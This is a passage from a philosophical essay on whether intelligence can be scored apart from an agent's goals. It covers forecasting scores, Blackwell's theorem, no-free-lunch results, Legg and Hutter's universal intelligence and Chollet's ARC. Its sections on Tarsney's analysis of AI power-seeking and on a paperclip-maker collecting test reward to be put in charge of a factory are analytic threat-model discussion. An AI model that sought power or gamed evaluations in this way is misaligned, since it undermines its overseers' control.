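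With A's forecasts, the gardener leaves the plants uncovered on the safest days, at an average loss of 0.2, and pays 1 on all the others, for an average of (0.2 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4, or 0.80 a day. B never announces less than 0.11, so a gardener who relies on B pays 1 every day. The grower does better with B. A never announces more than 0.89, so a grower who relies on A leaves the heating off and loses an average of 5.0 a day to frost. When B announces 0.98, the grower pays 9 for heating instead of losing an average of 9.8, which lowers the average daily cost to 4.8.

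| Forecaster | Brier score | Gardener's daily cost | Grower's daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announces 0.5 every day | 0.250 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| A | 0.094 | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| B | 0.094 | 1.00 | 4.8 |
| C, who tells all four kinds apart | 0.090 | 0.80 | 4.8 |
| D, who calls both middle kinds 0.5 | 0.135 | 0.80 | 4.8 |

The grower gains nothing from A, and the gardener gains nothing from B, since each would do as well with a forecast of 0.5 every day. D has a much worse Brier score than A or B, but it serves both people as well as C does. D's weakness hurts people with middling costs. Someone who pays 5 to avoid a loss of 10 would spend 3.05 a day with A or B and 3.80 with D.

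If B claimed to be as good a forecaster as A, the Brier score would support the claim but the gardener would reject it, because the gardener weights B's errors differently than the score does. Neither assessment depends on a mistake about frost.

### What an accuracy score averages over

The Brier score is less neutral than it looks. Its formula mentions only forecasts and outcomes, but *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) shows that it equals the average regret of people who act on the forecasts, with every ratio of cost to loss weighted equally. Regret here is the avoidable part of a person's expense. A and B tie because users like the gardener gain exactly as much in total from A as users like the grower gain from B. Those whose cost is between a fifth and four fifths of the loss do equally well with either.

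Other scores weight the users differently. The logarithmic score penalises a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It is also an average over users, but it weights each ratio c in proportion to 1 / (c(1 − c)), so ratios near 0 and 1 count most. Someone who would act on a 1 per cent chance counts about 25 times as much as someone who would act only if the chance were at least 50 per cent.

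The Brier score and the logarithmic score can therefore disagree about who is the better forecaster. Suppose that the four kinds of day have frost probabilities of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6. One forecaster can distinguish only between the two low-risk kinds and announces 0.5 on the other days. Another can distinguish only between the two high-risk kinds and announces 0.05 on the other days. Lower is better on both scores. The second forecaster has the better Brier score, 0.144 against 0.148, but the first has the better logarithmic score, 0.617 bits against 0.629.

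These properties extend beyond the two formulas. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, which most people would want of any measure of accuracy. According to *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), every sufficiently regular proper score for yes-or-no events is a weighted combination of the losses of users with different ratios, and every such combination is a proper score. This general result goes back to Schervish's *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989). *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) concludes that anyone who picks a score is assuming that its cost structure suits the task.

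The choice of scoring rule can also affect what a predictor learns. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) reports an experiment that trained language models to forecast news events 7 to 90 days ahead. The experiment compared five scoring rules as the source of reward, keeping the model, the data and the amount of training the same. In theory all five reward the same honest probabilities, but the models trained with them ended up as different forecasters. A developer who wants a good predictor and has no particular use in mind still has to choose one of these rules.

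This partly supports Arepo's suspicion. The list of which days a forecaster can tell apart is a fact about the forecaster and doesn't depend on anyone's goals. Goals matter when someone turns the list into a number. Sometimes there is good reason to prefer one weighting. *GenCast* says that for severe weather, costs of roughly 1 to 20 per cent of the loss are more typical, and most users in that range would be better off with A. A weather service could therefore rank A above B, but it would be relying on its users' goals.

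### Blackwell's theorem

C is at least as good as A for everyone. Anyone who has C's forecasts can turn them into A's by replacing each 0.8 and each 0.98 with 0.89, so any user can do at least as well with C as with A by degrading C's forecasts and acting as they would have with A's. The same argument works if the degrading involves chance, such as tossing a coin to decide whether to keep each forecast or replace it with a random number.

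The statistician David Blackwell studied whether the reverse is also true. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), he calls one source of information, A, more informative than another, B, if people who use A can achieve any average losses they could achieve with B, in every possible decision problem. He proved that A is more informative than B whenever B is a degraded copy of A. The converse implies that if B is not a degraded copy of A, someone with some set of options and losses does better with B. Blackwell's 1951 paper proved the converse only for cases with two possible states of the world, such as frost and no frost, and left the general case open. Sherman and Stein then extended the result to sources with a finite number of possible results, and Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) gave a new proof that removed this restriction.

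The full theorem is that one source is at least as good as another for every decision-maker exactly when the other is a degraded copy of it. We can therefore rank some predictors without choosing a goal, but many pairs remain unranked. A's forecasts don't distinguish between the two high-risk kinds of day, and B's don't distinguish between the low-risk kinds, so neither source is a degraded copy of the other. The theorem then implies that each source is better than the other for some decision-maker, and the gardener and the grower are examples.

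DeGroot and Fienberg applied Blackwell's idea to weather forecasters. Among well-calibrated forecasters, the one who is always certain and always right ranks highest, and the one who announces the long-run frequency every day ranks lowest. Roughly speaking, one forecaster ranks above another if their probabilities spread further towards 0 and 1. Since this leaves many pairs unranked, they introduced scoring rules to order all the forecasters. Any strictly proper rule preserves the rankings from Blackwell's theorem, but different rules order the remaining pairs differently.

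The gaps also occur with real models. In *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025), the Brier score and a measure of calibration error ranked two language models, Gemini and Qwen, in opposite orders. The paper proposes InfoGap, an estimate of how large an advantage one predictor can have over another across decision problems. It was 0.215 for Gemini over Qwen and 0.082 for Qwen over Gemini. Gemini looks better on the whole, but some decision-makers would apparently be right to prefer Qwen.

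Considering fewer kinds of decision can make it possible to rank more pairs. *Experiments in the Linear Convex Order* (Chen, 2025) proposes two rankings, for choices between two actions and for collections of such choices, that order some sources Blackwell's test leaves unranked. They still leave A and B unranked, because the gardener and the grower already choose between only two actions, protecting or not protecting. Blackwell showed that when there are only two states of the world, a predictor that is at least as good as another for every choice between two actions is also at least as good for choices among any number of actions.

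### Search when every problem is equally likely

Planning involves searching through possible plans for a good one. Walking uphill is a sensible way to find a mountain's summit in fog, but Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that hill climbing does no better than hill descending or choosing points at random when results are averaged over all possible landscapes.

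In their set-up, there is a finite set of options, and each option has one of a finite number of values. A problem, f, is any assignment of values to options. The searcher tries one option at a time, learns its value, and uses what it has seen so far to choose the next. The theorem says that for any two search algorithms, a₁ and a₂,

Σ P(d given f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d given f, m, a₂)

where the sum runs over every possible problem f, and d is the list of values that the searcher has seen after trying m different options. If all problems are equally likely, then, every algorithm has the same chance of seeing any given list of values. It follows that no way of judging an algorithm by the values it finds can separate one from another on average.

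To see why, suppose there are three closed boxes, each either empty or holding a coin, which makes eight possible arrangements. If a searcher opens the first box and finds it empty, four arrangements remain. The second box holds a coin in two of them, and so does the third, so opening the first box doesn't help the searcher choose between the other two. The same is true after any number of boxes, because the theorem gives equal weight to every way of filling the remaining boxes, including those that break whatever pattern the searcher has noticed.

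The theorem matters for the phrase "any goal" because a plan's value depends on both what it leads to and how much the agent wants that. Even in a fixed world, changing what the agent wants can produce every possible assignment of values to plans. Most of the resulting goals have no pattern. For example, an agent might want exactly 4,017 paperclips, hate having 4,016 or 4,018, and be mildly pleased by 12. If planning skill means average success over all possible goals, weighted equally, and a searcher learns a plan's value only by trying it, then all searchers are equally skilled.

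That last condition matters because most people don't plan this way. Wolpert and Macready exclude methods such as branch and bound, which use the known structure of a problem to judge partly finished solutions. Someone who wants to be in Rome by evening can reject every plan that starts with a slow boat without trying any of them. The theorem also covers only the number of options tried, not the time taken to choose them. So it doesn't show that an agent that understands its own goal can plan no better than chance.

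Two algorithms with equal average performance can also differ in ways that people would care about. One may do far better than the other on a few problems and slightly worse on many. Wolpert and Macready show that some pairs of algorithms differ in this way. A person who feared disaster and a person who wanted steady results might disagree about which algorithm was better, even though the two have the same average under the theorem.

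### Do real problems have something in common?

The standard reply is that nobody faces a random selection from all possible problems. Wolpert and Macready accept this, and say that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems it is likely to be used on. Years of research on the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a set of cities, have produced algorithms suited to the versions that researchers care about. But they add that structure in the problems helps only if the designer knows what it is and builds it into the algorithm.

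Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that one kind of structure is so widespread that a single learner can exploit it almost everywhere. They discuss a related theorem about learning to label examples, which shows that every learner is right about unseen examples half the time on average across all possible problems with two labels. They note that nearly all of these problems are patternless. The Kolmogorov complexity of data is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and for data picked at random, that program is almost always about as long as the data. Real data sets are much more compressible.

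Their experiments suggest that neural networks are broadly biased towards simple patterns. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, rearranged them into the shape of images, and gave them to networks designed for pictures. The tables had no spatial pattern to use, yet the networks compressed the labels well enough for the researchers to prove that these networks would do well on unseen cases. The language model GPT-3 also assigned higher probabilities to simple number sequences than to complex ones, and this bias was stronger in larger versions.

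This is good evidence that prediction can be general in the world we live in, but the case for general search is weaker. In *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) assumed that simple problems are more likely than complex ones. They gave each problem a probability proportional to 2 to the power of −K, where K is its Kolmogorov complexity, so each extra bit of complexity halves the probability. Under this assumption, some algorithms outperform others when there are enough options to search. However, the expected number of tries needed to find the best option still grows in proportion to the number of options, whatever the algorithm.

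The reason is that some problems are simple to describe but hard to solve. For example, a safe with a million possible combinations can be described by saying that every combination fails except one particular number. Yet if all the combinations are equally likely, anyone who can only turn the dial, however intelligent, will need about 500,000 tries on average. Everitt and colleagues warn against overstating their result, because the proportion of options that an algorithm has to try could be extremely small. The result does show that a preference for simplicity helps less with search than with prediction, where it is optimal in a certain theoretical sense.

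A genius would probably look for where the owner had written down the combination instead of turning the dial. This works because the safe has an owner, and knowing how people behave and where they keep things is useful for many kinds of goals. An agent that counts grains of sand and one that makes paperclips deal with the same materials and people, so much of what helps one plan will also help the other. Most of the patternless goals that make the theorem true are also ones that Armstrong excludes from his version of the thesis because they are too complicated for an agent to work with.

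So the reply to the theorem succeeds, but it replaces one weighting of problems with another. Some formal measures of intelligence explicitly give simpler environments more weight.

### Ranking means by power

Money, knowledge and staying alive help with nearly any goal, so it may seem possible to score means-ends reasoning without knowing what an agent wants. If there were a complete ranking of positions by how much they enable an agent to do, an observer could judge how well the agent chooses its means by how far up the ranking it moves.

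In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney examines whether such a ranking exists. He represents an agent's position by the set of lotteries it could bring about from there, where a lottery gives a probability to each possible final outcome. To represent ignorance of the agent's goals, he draws its utility function at random. The draw must not favour any outcome or rule out any utility function in advance, and the agent must prefer some outcomes to others.

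On Tarsney's simplest definition, one position gives more power than another if it offers every lottery the other offers, plus others. An agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position, though it may have no use for the extra lotteries. The choice becomes almost certain if the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, as when extra money improves an agent's chances whatever it is trying to do. Free information can never leave an agent with less power by this definition, because the agent can always ignore it.

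These definitions resemble Blackwell's test, and they fail to rank some pairs of positions for the same reason. Most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others, so neither set of lotteries contains the other. Tarsney tries looser definitions that compare the sets after relabelling the outcomes, so that power doesn't depend on which outcomes an agent can bring about. These rank more pairs, but not all. He requires that a random agent always be more likely to choose the higher-ranked position, however its goals are drawn within the three conditions, and he proves that no ranking of every pair can meet this requirement.

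His proof uses a choice between two positions. Suppose that there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, and the other nine then have a chance of 1/9 each. In the other position, the agent can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/4, and the other nine then have a chance of 1/12 each. Which position is better depends on how the agent's utilities are spread:

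| Agent | Can rule out one outcome | Can make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes are worth 1, one is worth 0 | 1 | 11/12 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, nine are worth 0 | 1/9 | 1/4 |

An agent satisfied with nine of the ten outcomes wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while an agent satisfied with only one wants the best possible chance of getting it. To score the agent, an observer who knew nothing about which outcomes it preferred would still have to know which kind of agent it was. Treating all outcomes alike to avoid favouring any goal does not remove this requirement, because any of the ten outcomes could be the exceptional one for either kind of agent.

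The top of the scale is an exception. Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is at least as good as any other position for every agent that maximises expected utility, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney therefore thinks power-seeking is easier to predict in an agent that has a good chance of dominating the world than in one that lives among many rivals, where pursuing power is risky and rules out such things as a quiet private life.

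### What "in general" can mean

Bostrom's phrase "in general" could mean that a more intelligent agent is at least as good at serving every goal. This reading doesn't require weighting some goals against others, and it works best when the difference in ability is large. A system that can reproduce everything another knows and does, using negligible time and resources, and can do more besides, is more capable whatever the goal. A superintelligence might be more capable than a person in this sense. Two people, or two rival AI systems, can seldom be ranked this way, because each can usually do something the other can't.

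The phrase could also mean that a more intelligent agent does better on average over some range of goals and problems. This average can rank any two agents, but only after someone has chosen how to weight the goals and problems. Treating outcomes symmetrically doesn't settle that choice. For example, the Brier and logarithmic scores both treat frost and no frost symmetrically but can still rank forecasters in opposite orders, just as the two sorts of agent in Tarsney's proof rank the positions in opposite orders.

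The idea of skill at prediction and planning can't by itself provide a single scale that ranks every pair of agents. If the vertical axis of Bostrom's graph is meant to be such a scale, nobody has constructed it yet.

The orthogonality thesis may not require the whole scale. Two agents can be called equally skilled, without measuring either, if they have the same machinery for predicting and planning. If the gardener and the grower both relied on C, they would be equally good at forecasting frost, even though they want different things and save different amounts. On this reading, the thesis is that whatever machinery serves one goal could serve almost any other.

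That is plausible for C, who makes every distinction that either person needs. It is less plausible for a forecaster with little memory, such as one that can learn to give only two different forecasts. The gardener's ideal forecaster of this kind would pick out the days with a 0.02 chance of frost and announce 0.66, the average, on all the others. The grower's would pick out the days with a 0.98 chance and announce 0.34, the average, on the rest. If the two people exchanged forecasters, the gardener would go back to covering the plants every day and the grower to leaving the heating off, as they would with no forecasts. Each forecaster would have to learn a new distinction to be useful to its new owner.

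## Formal measures of intelligence and the goals they assume

Some computer scientists have proposed formulas that measure any agent's intelligence on a single scale. Each formula needs rules for how much each problem counts and what goals the agent is supposed to have. The best-known formula comes from Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which starts with the informal definition that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ..." and expresses each part mathematically.

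They first had to decide where the goals come from. They allowed that an agent without any goal might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but nobody could observe its intelligence. Building a goal into each agent would limit it to that one goal, and explaining a goal in words would exclude every agent that lacks language. So they borrowed the method of animal trainers. Every agent has the same fixed aim of collecting as much reward as possible, and the tester decides what earns it. A dog may only want treats, but a trainer can use them to make it fetch a stick or solve a puzzle.

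### Universal intelligence, term by term

Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of an agent as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, a rule that determines what the agent observes and how much reward it gets after each action. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.

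In one of their examples, a player repeatedly guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. If guessing correctly every time would earn a total of 1, a player who always guesses one head has a V of 0.5, because one head comes up half the time. A player who always guesses two heads has a V of 0.25. A better agent would also keep count of the results and change its guess if the coins turned out to be biased.

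The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit of program length, so simple environments count most. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. A person who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although a polynomial also fits them and continues with 58. Legg and Hutter argue that intelligent agents reason this way and that a measure should reward them for it. The unequal weights also keep the no-free-lunch theorem from applying.

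The formula puts simple agents in a sensible order. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it does well in one fairly complex environment and badly elsewhere. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well scores higher, since it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment. A program that remembers two steps back scores higher still, and one that also looks two steps ahead scores highest.

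AIXI, the idealised agent on which Armstrong's argument relies, gets the highest possible score. It first weights each environment as the formula does, then revises the weights according to how well each environment fits what it has seen. Before each action, it considers every possible future and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Its top score is expected because Legg and Hutter derived the measure from an earlier ranking that Hutter had built around AIXI.

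Like AIXI, the score cannot be computed exactly, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to turn the definition into a practical test by approximating it.

### Weighting environments also weights goals

If the tester in the coin game rewarded wrong guesses instead of right ones, the coins would behave as before, but under the formula this would be a different environment. Always guessing one head, which was the best policy for fair coins, would become the worst, with a V of 0.5 against 0.75 for always guessing two. An environment therefore includes a goal as well as a world, so a weight on environments is also a weight on goals. Legg and Hutter say that a "more accurate framework" would have a separate goal system to interpret the state of the world and hand out rewards, but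 they folded it into the environment for convenience.

A small example shows how much the weights can matter. Two robots, A and B, pack boxes in the same warehouse. A is fast and careless, while B is slower and more careful. One environment rewards packing quickly, and the other rewards packing without breaking anything. If the first environment can be described by a one-bit program and the second needs three bits (real programs would be far longer), their weights are 0.5 and 0.125.

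| | Reward for speed | Reward for care | Score with weights 0.5 and 0.125 | Score with weights 0.125 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.475 | 0.213 |
| Robot B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.338 | 0.413 |

Robot A leads with the first set of weights and robot B leads when the weights are swapped, though neither robot has changed. A leads only if speed counts at least 1.25 times as much as care.

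The weights depend on the "reference machine" that runs the programs (roughly, the programming language). A language with a built-in command for detecting breakages would make the second environment's program shorter. If it saved two bits, both environments would weigh 0.5, and B would lead by 0.60 to 0.55.

Legg and Hutter knew that changing the reference machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. Changing the machine alters each weight by at most a constant factor, which makes little difference in many uses of Kolmogorov complexity. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of machine can almost entirely determine an agent's intelligence score.

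A policy specifies what an agent does in each situation. Leike and Hutter take any policy that a computer could follow, even doing nothing, and imagine an environment that behaves normally until the agent departs from that policy, then never gives reward again. A reference machine can give this environment so much weight that the policy scores as close to the maximum as one likes. They also show that AIXI, built for one reference machine, can score close to zero when tested with another. The second machine only needs to favour an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to permanent failure and every other first action leads to permanent success. They conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

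Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these contrived machines are unnatural choices, but they report that attempts to define a natural one have failed. Requiring that the machine translate easily to and from some standard machine only raises the question of which standard to choose. A rigged machine can also differ very little from an ordinary one. They estimate that a machine that keeps AIXI following a policy whenever that policy's expected reward is above 0.001 needs only about ten extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs.

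Leike and Hutter prove that no policy does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some, because there is always an environment that gives the other policy more reward. If one did, the choice of weights would not matter when comparing the two. Any ranking therefore requires giving some environments more weight than others, or excluding some.

Occam's razor gives only partial help in choosing the weights. It is a principle for choosing between explanations, and it may be reasonable to expect the world to follow simple laws. But that doesn't mean success at a goal matters more when the goal is quick to describe. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes Legg and Hutter's link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects their appeal to Occam's razor.

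### Agents that do not want the reward

Another of Legg and Hutter's examples is a playground slide. An agent gets a small reward for resting at the bottom, nothing for climbing, and a larger reward for sliding down. They treat an agent that always rests as shortsighted, because it never gives up a small reward now for a larger one on the next step. That diagnosis is right if the agent wants the reward, but an agent that knew what climbing would earn and preferred to rest would get the same score.

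In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, Alexander and Hutter (2021) studied the extreme case of an agent that wants the opposite of the reward. They let environments give punishments too, with rewards running from −1 to 1. Each environment then has a mirror image in which the sign of every reward is flipped. Each agent also has a "dual", which acts as the agent would if it mistook rewards for punishments and vice versa. If the reference machine treats every environment and its mirror image as equally complex, the dual's score is exactly the negative of the agent's. They showed how to convert any machine into one of this kind by making each program begin with a keyword that specifies whether positive numbers are good or bad.

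On such a machine, AIXI's dual has the lowest score of any agent, though it needs as much ingenuity as AIXI does. Leike and Hutter, who call a reward-minimising version of AIXI its "twin sister", note that scoring very low is as hard as scoring very high.

A simple case shows what happens to other goals. A room has a red lever and a blue one. In one environment, pulling the red lever gives a reward of 1 and pulling the blue one gives a reward of -1. In the mirror environment, the rewards are reversed. The table gives each agent's average reward per pull once it has had time to learn which lever gives the positive reward.

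| Agent | Red lever pays | Blue lever pays | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants reward | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wants punishment | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wants the blue lever pulled | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pulls levers at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third agent might be brilliant enough to find the key if someone locked the blue lever in a safe, yet it gets the same score as an agent that pulls levers at random. Alexander and Hutter prove more generally that any agent whose actions don't depend on the rewards scores zero, because whatever it gains by luck in one environment it loses in the same environment with the sign of every reward reversed.

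They suggest that one could ignore the minus sign and use the absolute value of the score. A pupil who gets every answer wrong on a true-or-false test probably knows the right answers, so one might give the pupil credit for knowing them. They say using the absolute value would fit Bostrom's orthogonality thesis better, but they decline to call either score the better measure. The ordinary score measures performance, and the absolute value measures how consistently an agent drives rewards to one extreme or the other.

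Taking the absolute value of the score gives credit to the agent that wants punishment, but not to the one that wants the blue lever pulled, because its score is zero. Bostrom's examples are mostly of the second kind. A paperclip-maker doesn't care about the tester's reward for its own sake. It would score well only if it had some other reason to collect the reward, for example if it could spend the reward on wire, or if it expected people to put the highest scorer in charge of a factory. A low score could then mean either that it planned poorly or that it saw no way to get paperclips from the test. Universal intelligence gives many able agents low scores because of their goals, so it can't serve as the vertical axis of Bostrom's graph without a correction.

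### Scoring the planner over many goals

The natural correction is to separate the agent's skill from its goal and score only the skill. A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each state or action and so defines what counts as success. A planner is a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. If R is a reward function and p is a planner, then p(R) is what the planner would do if it had the goal R, and its score is

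S(p) = Σ w(R) × V(p(R), R)

where w(R) is the weight given to each goal and V measures how well the policy does by that goal's own standard. The tester hands the planner one goal after another and never asks what it wants for itself. The agent that wanted the blue lever pulled might now get full marks, because the test would lift out its planner and run it with the goal of collecting reward. A paperclip-maker and a sand-counter built around the same planner get the same score, as the orthogonality thesis requires.

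Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2023), in *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence*, define planning as the ability to choose, "in a timely manner", actions that will take the world from its present state to any desired one. They include the time condition because a system with unlimited time could try everything. They treat having a goal as a separate property, agency, which even a simple control system has without being intelligent.

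With this correction, the tester must still decide how much each goal counts, and two planners that are good at different goals can swap ranks depending on those weights, as the two robots did.

The skill of a real planner may also be tied to particular goals. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) describes research on people who were asked to find a route through a set of points. When the points are few, people find nearly the shortest route possible. When asked for the longest route through the same points, they do worse than the very simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. People seem to solve the shortest-route problem largely by eye, with perceptual abilities that evolved for getting around. So the reasoning about the true-or-false test doesn't carry over to every task, because someone who is excellent at minimizing a quantity may be poor at maximizing it.

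S(p) is hardest to compute for agents whose goals nobody can replace, because a tester has to know what the planner would do with goals it has never had. A tester can easily find this out for a route-finding program, which takes a destination as its input. But nobody knows how to replace one final goal with another in a person or an animal. A tester can offer money or food, but this only adds an instrumental goal, and it works only if the agent wants the reward enough to try. Legg and Hutter add that when animals are tested with rewards, learning what the task is becomes hard to separate from solving it.

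The behaviour of an agent of this kind shows its planner's output for at most one goal, and many planners could produce the same output for that goal but different outputs for every other. The score then describes a hypothetical version of the agent with other goals, and different assumptions about that version give different scores. If the agent's skill and goal are so entangled that its machinery could not work with any other goal, there may be no fact about what the score should be.

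This limits how well the corrected measure can test the orthogonality thesis. It gives a clear answer for agents built with a replaceable goal, for which Armstrong already considered the thesis trivially true, but its answer is least clear for brains and neural networks, where the thesis could be false.

### Optimization power

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky took the opposite course in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) and scored each agent by its own goal. The measure needs a ranking of possible outcomes by the agent's preferences and a way to measure what share of all outcomes any group of them makes up. The score, in bits, is the number of times 1 must be halved to reach the share of outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the agent achieved. If only one outcome in 1,024 is at least as good as the one achieved, the agent exerted 10 bits of optimization power. If only one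 in a million is, it exerted about 20.

One advantage is that the paperclip-maker no longer scores lower for wanting paperclips. Another is that the measure avoids comparing one agent's units of utility with another's, because it uses only the ranking of the outcomes.

The measure is still not neutral between goals. In Tarsney's proof, one agent is satisfied with nine of the ten outcomes and the other with only one. Suppose both always get what they want. If all ten outcomes count equally, the first agent scores about 0.15 bits, because nine tenths of the outcomes are as good as the one it achieves, and the second scores about 3.3 bits, because only one tenth are. Both plan perfectly, but the agent that is harder to please appears more than twenty times as powerful. A long-lived agent with modest wishes could never score high, however intelligent it was.

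The share of outcomes also depends on how one counts them. If one tester distinguishes a thousand ways for a project to fail and another sees only one, success is a smaller share of the first tester's outcomes and earns more bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of several such measures, uses a default probability distribution to weight the outcomes. One can take this distribution to describe what would happen if the agent did nothing, but then someone has to define what counts as doing nothing.

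Even with a fixed count, the measure depends only on how good the result is, not on how the agent got it. One objection in the discussion of *Measuring Optimization Power* was that a program that plays draughts perfectly follows a fixed procedure, much as water runs downhill, so it seemed odd to say that playing draughts takes any optimization power. Whether a problem is hard depends on the mind that faces it. The measure also counts results that an agent owes to money or luck, so it is closer to Armstrong's "efficiency" than to Bostrom's capacity for reasoning.

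Its most serious limitation is that the tester must know the agent's preferences beforehand. If the tester instead infers them from the result, by assuming that whatever happened was what the agent wanted most, every agent gets the highest possible score, and so would a falling stone, wherever it landed.

### Chollet's measure of learning

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that performance is the wrong thing to measure, because a developer can give a system almost any level of skill at a known task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data. He considers skill a product of intelligence, and defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and what it has experienced since.

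In outline, the contribution of each task to a system's score is

task value × skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks. Generalization difficulty is high when the simplest program that did well in training needs a lot of changes to cope with the situations in the final test. "Priors" means the share of the solution that the system already contained, and "experience" means the relevant new information that it took in while learning. If two systems reach the same skill at an equally difficult task, but one needed three times as much prior knowledge and experience, it gets a third of the credit. A chess program that contains all the right moves from the start gets almost none, because the task involves no generalization for it.

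Chollet is more explicit than Legg and Hutter about where values enter his formula. He calls the value of each task "subjective" and says that it sets the frame of reference. To measure human-like intelligence, one gives high values to tasks that matter to people and no value to the rest. He rejects a single absolute scale of intelligence and compares the mind to the body. Some people are generally fitter than others, and people who do well in one sport tend to do well in others, but no athlete is fit for the surface of Venus.

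Chollet assumes that the system's "goal" is to produce programs that score well on the task, and he says that he does not attempt to model why it should pursue this goal. A system that could learn very quickly but did not pursue this goal would look like a slow learner. The score on each task, like the reward in universal intelligence, measures ability only if the system aims for a high score.

Chollet also designed a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only basic knowledge of objects, agents, small numbers and simple geometry, which Chollet thought people are born with. According to *PotARCin* (2026), the first version challenged the best AI models for several years, until reasoning models came close to solving all of it, and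 two successors, ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, followed. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2 reached 24 per cent on the private puzzles.

These results are hard to interpret as measures of intelligence as Chollet defined it, because the test records how many puzzles a system solves, while his definition concerns how efficiently it learns. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) compared cost and performance and found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. That comparison doesn't measure Chollet's kind of efficiency either, because his formula counts information and leaves out the cost of computing, which he mentions only as a possible addition. *PotARCin* examines whether a model that solves a puzzle has acquired the rule as a skill it can reuse in closely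 related problems. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that a test built around one class of puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for those puzzles. It also notes that the definition does not depend on whether a system can set its own goals.

### Intelligence as a property of agents in contexts

Chollet defines the scale relative to a range of tasks but still assigns the score to the system. Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, go further and argue that intelligence does not belong to agents on their own. They define it as a disposition to perform tasks successfully, and argue that this disposition usually belongs to an agent together with parts of its surroundings. Similarly, a battery, a wire and a socket together have the disposition to light a bulb, although none of them has it alone.

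They adapt a well-known philosophical example about Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease. Otto can still reach a museum in Manhattan, though slowly, because the regular street grid limits how lost he can get. Notto has the same disease but carries a notebook of directions, so he gets there much faster. Wotto has lost his phone in the woods and can only wander. The three men's brains may be equally impaired, but their ability to find their way differs greatly.

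In another of their examples, Fred is a master maker of stone axes in the Stone Age, and George pushes buttons in an automated factory in the year 3000. George makes far better tools with far less effort. He would easily beat Fred on a modern aptitude test, but he would fail a test of the skills that Fred's world required. Imagining both of them growing up in George's world might not settle who is more intelligent, because Fred succeeded partly through his fine control of his hands and his ability to submit to authority during a long apprenticeship, and those traits might not help him there.

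Barack and Jaegle conclude that there is no single scale for comparing agents across contexts. In their view, a weighted set of tests is just one particular task, that of doing well on that combination. They apply this to both IQ tests and Legg and Hutter's formula. If one agent scores 1 and 0 on two tests and another scores 0.5 on both, they count as equally intelligent under equal weights, but nothing about the agents requires equal weights.

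This last argument is the strongest part of their case, and it agrees with what Leike and Hutter proved. The claim that intelligence belongs to the agent and its context together is easier to dispute. A plant needs carbon dioxide to make oxygen, but the carbon dioxide isn't part of the plant, and one could say likewise that the streets aren't part of Otto. Barack and Jaegle answer that something counts as part of the intelligent system if it is needed for one type of task in particular. Oxygen doesn't count, because Otto needs it for everything. They admit that this test will leave some cases unclear.

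They also allow comparisons when the task and the context stay the same. A healthy hiker who lost a phone in the same woods could learn to steer by the sun or by bent twigs, as they note in passing, but Wotto could not. Because the woods are the same, the difference comes from the hikers. So someone who accepts their whole account can still ask whether a paperclip-maker and a sand-counter would do equally well at the same task, in the same place and with the same tools. The answer would hold for that place and that task.

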